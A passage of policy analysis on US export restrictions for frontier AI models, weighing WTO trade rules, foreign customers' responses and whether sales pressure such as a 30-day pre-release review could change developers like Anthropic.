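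Under the WTO panels' reading, the US government would struggle to explain how a powerful chatbot created an emergency in its relations with Canada. It could much more easily defend limits on customers linked to hostile intelligence services. Winning a case might not help the country that complained, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since late 2019, and the United States can leave a ruling without effect by appealing it. Its trading partners are more likely to respond by buying elsewhere or adopting their own conditions. The European Union, for example, could require American developers to submit models to its testers before selling to European governments.

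### Better practice or other suppliers

Events in 2026 give some support to the view that foreign sales are enough to change developers' behaviour. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract term but gave ground after the export order. But the two demands were very different, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon limits it considered important, while Commerce wanted stronger safeguards, which the company already favoured in principle. A demand as modest as a 30-day review would probably need much less pressure than either.

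Anthropic's total revenue rose by about 47% in the quarter after the shutdown, so any customers who left were too few to stop it growing. That is some evidence against the opposing view that the threat mainly leads customers to protect themselves from American suppliers. Foreign buyers do have alternatives, and Palantir's advice shows that even an American contractor saw an advantage in recommending them. But many businesses may have kept Claude for difficult work while moving cheaper tasks to open-weight models, which would raise the Chinese share of traffic without doing much immediate harm to American revenue.

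Customers are likely to react differently to a delayed model than to a withdrawn one. A month's wait for a new model leaves their existing software working, whereas the June order broke products that already depended on Fable 5. But if Americans got each new model a month before everyone else, foreign companies would be at a lasting disadvantage and have a stronger reason to stop using American models. Making everyone wait would avoid that, but the export condition would then also restrict release within the United States.

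Total revenue cannot show whether foreign customers have begun to leave, because rapid growth at home could hide their departure. A better measure will be the foreign share of sales in Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company, compared with the one-third it reported for 2025.
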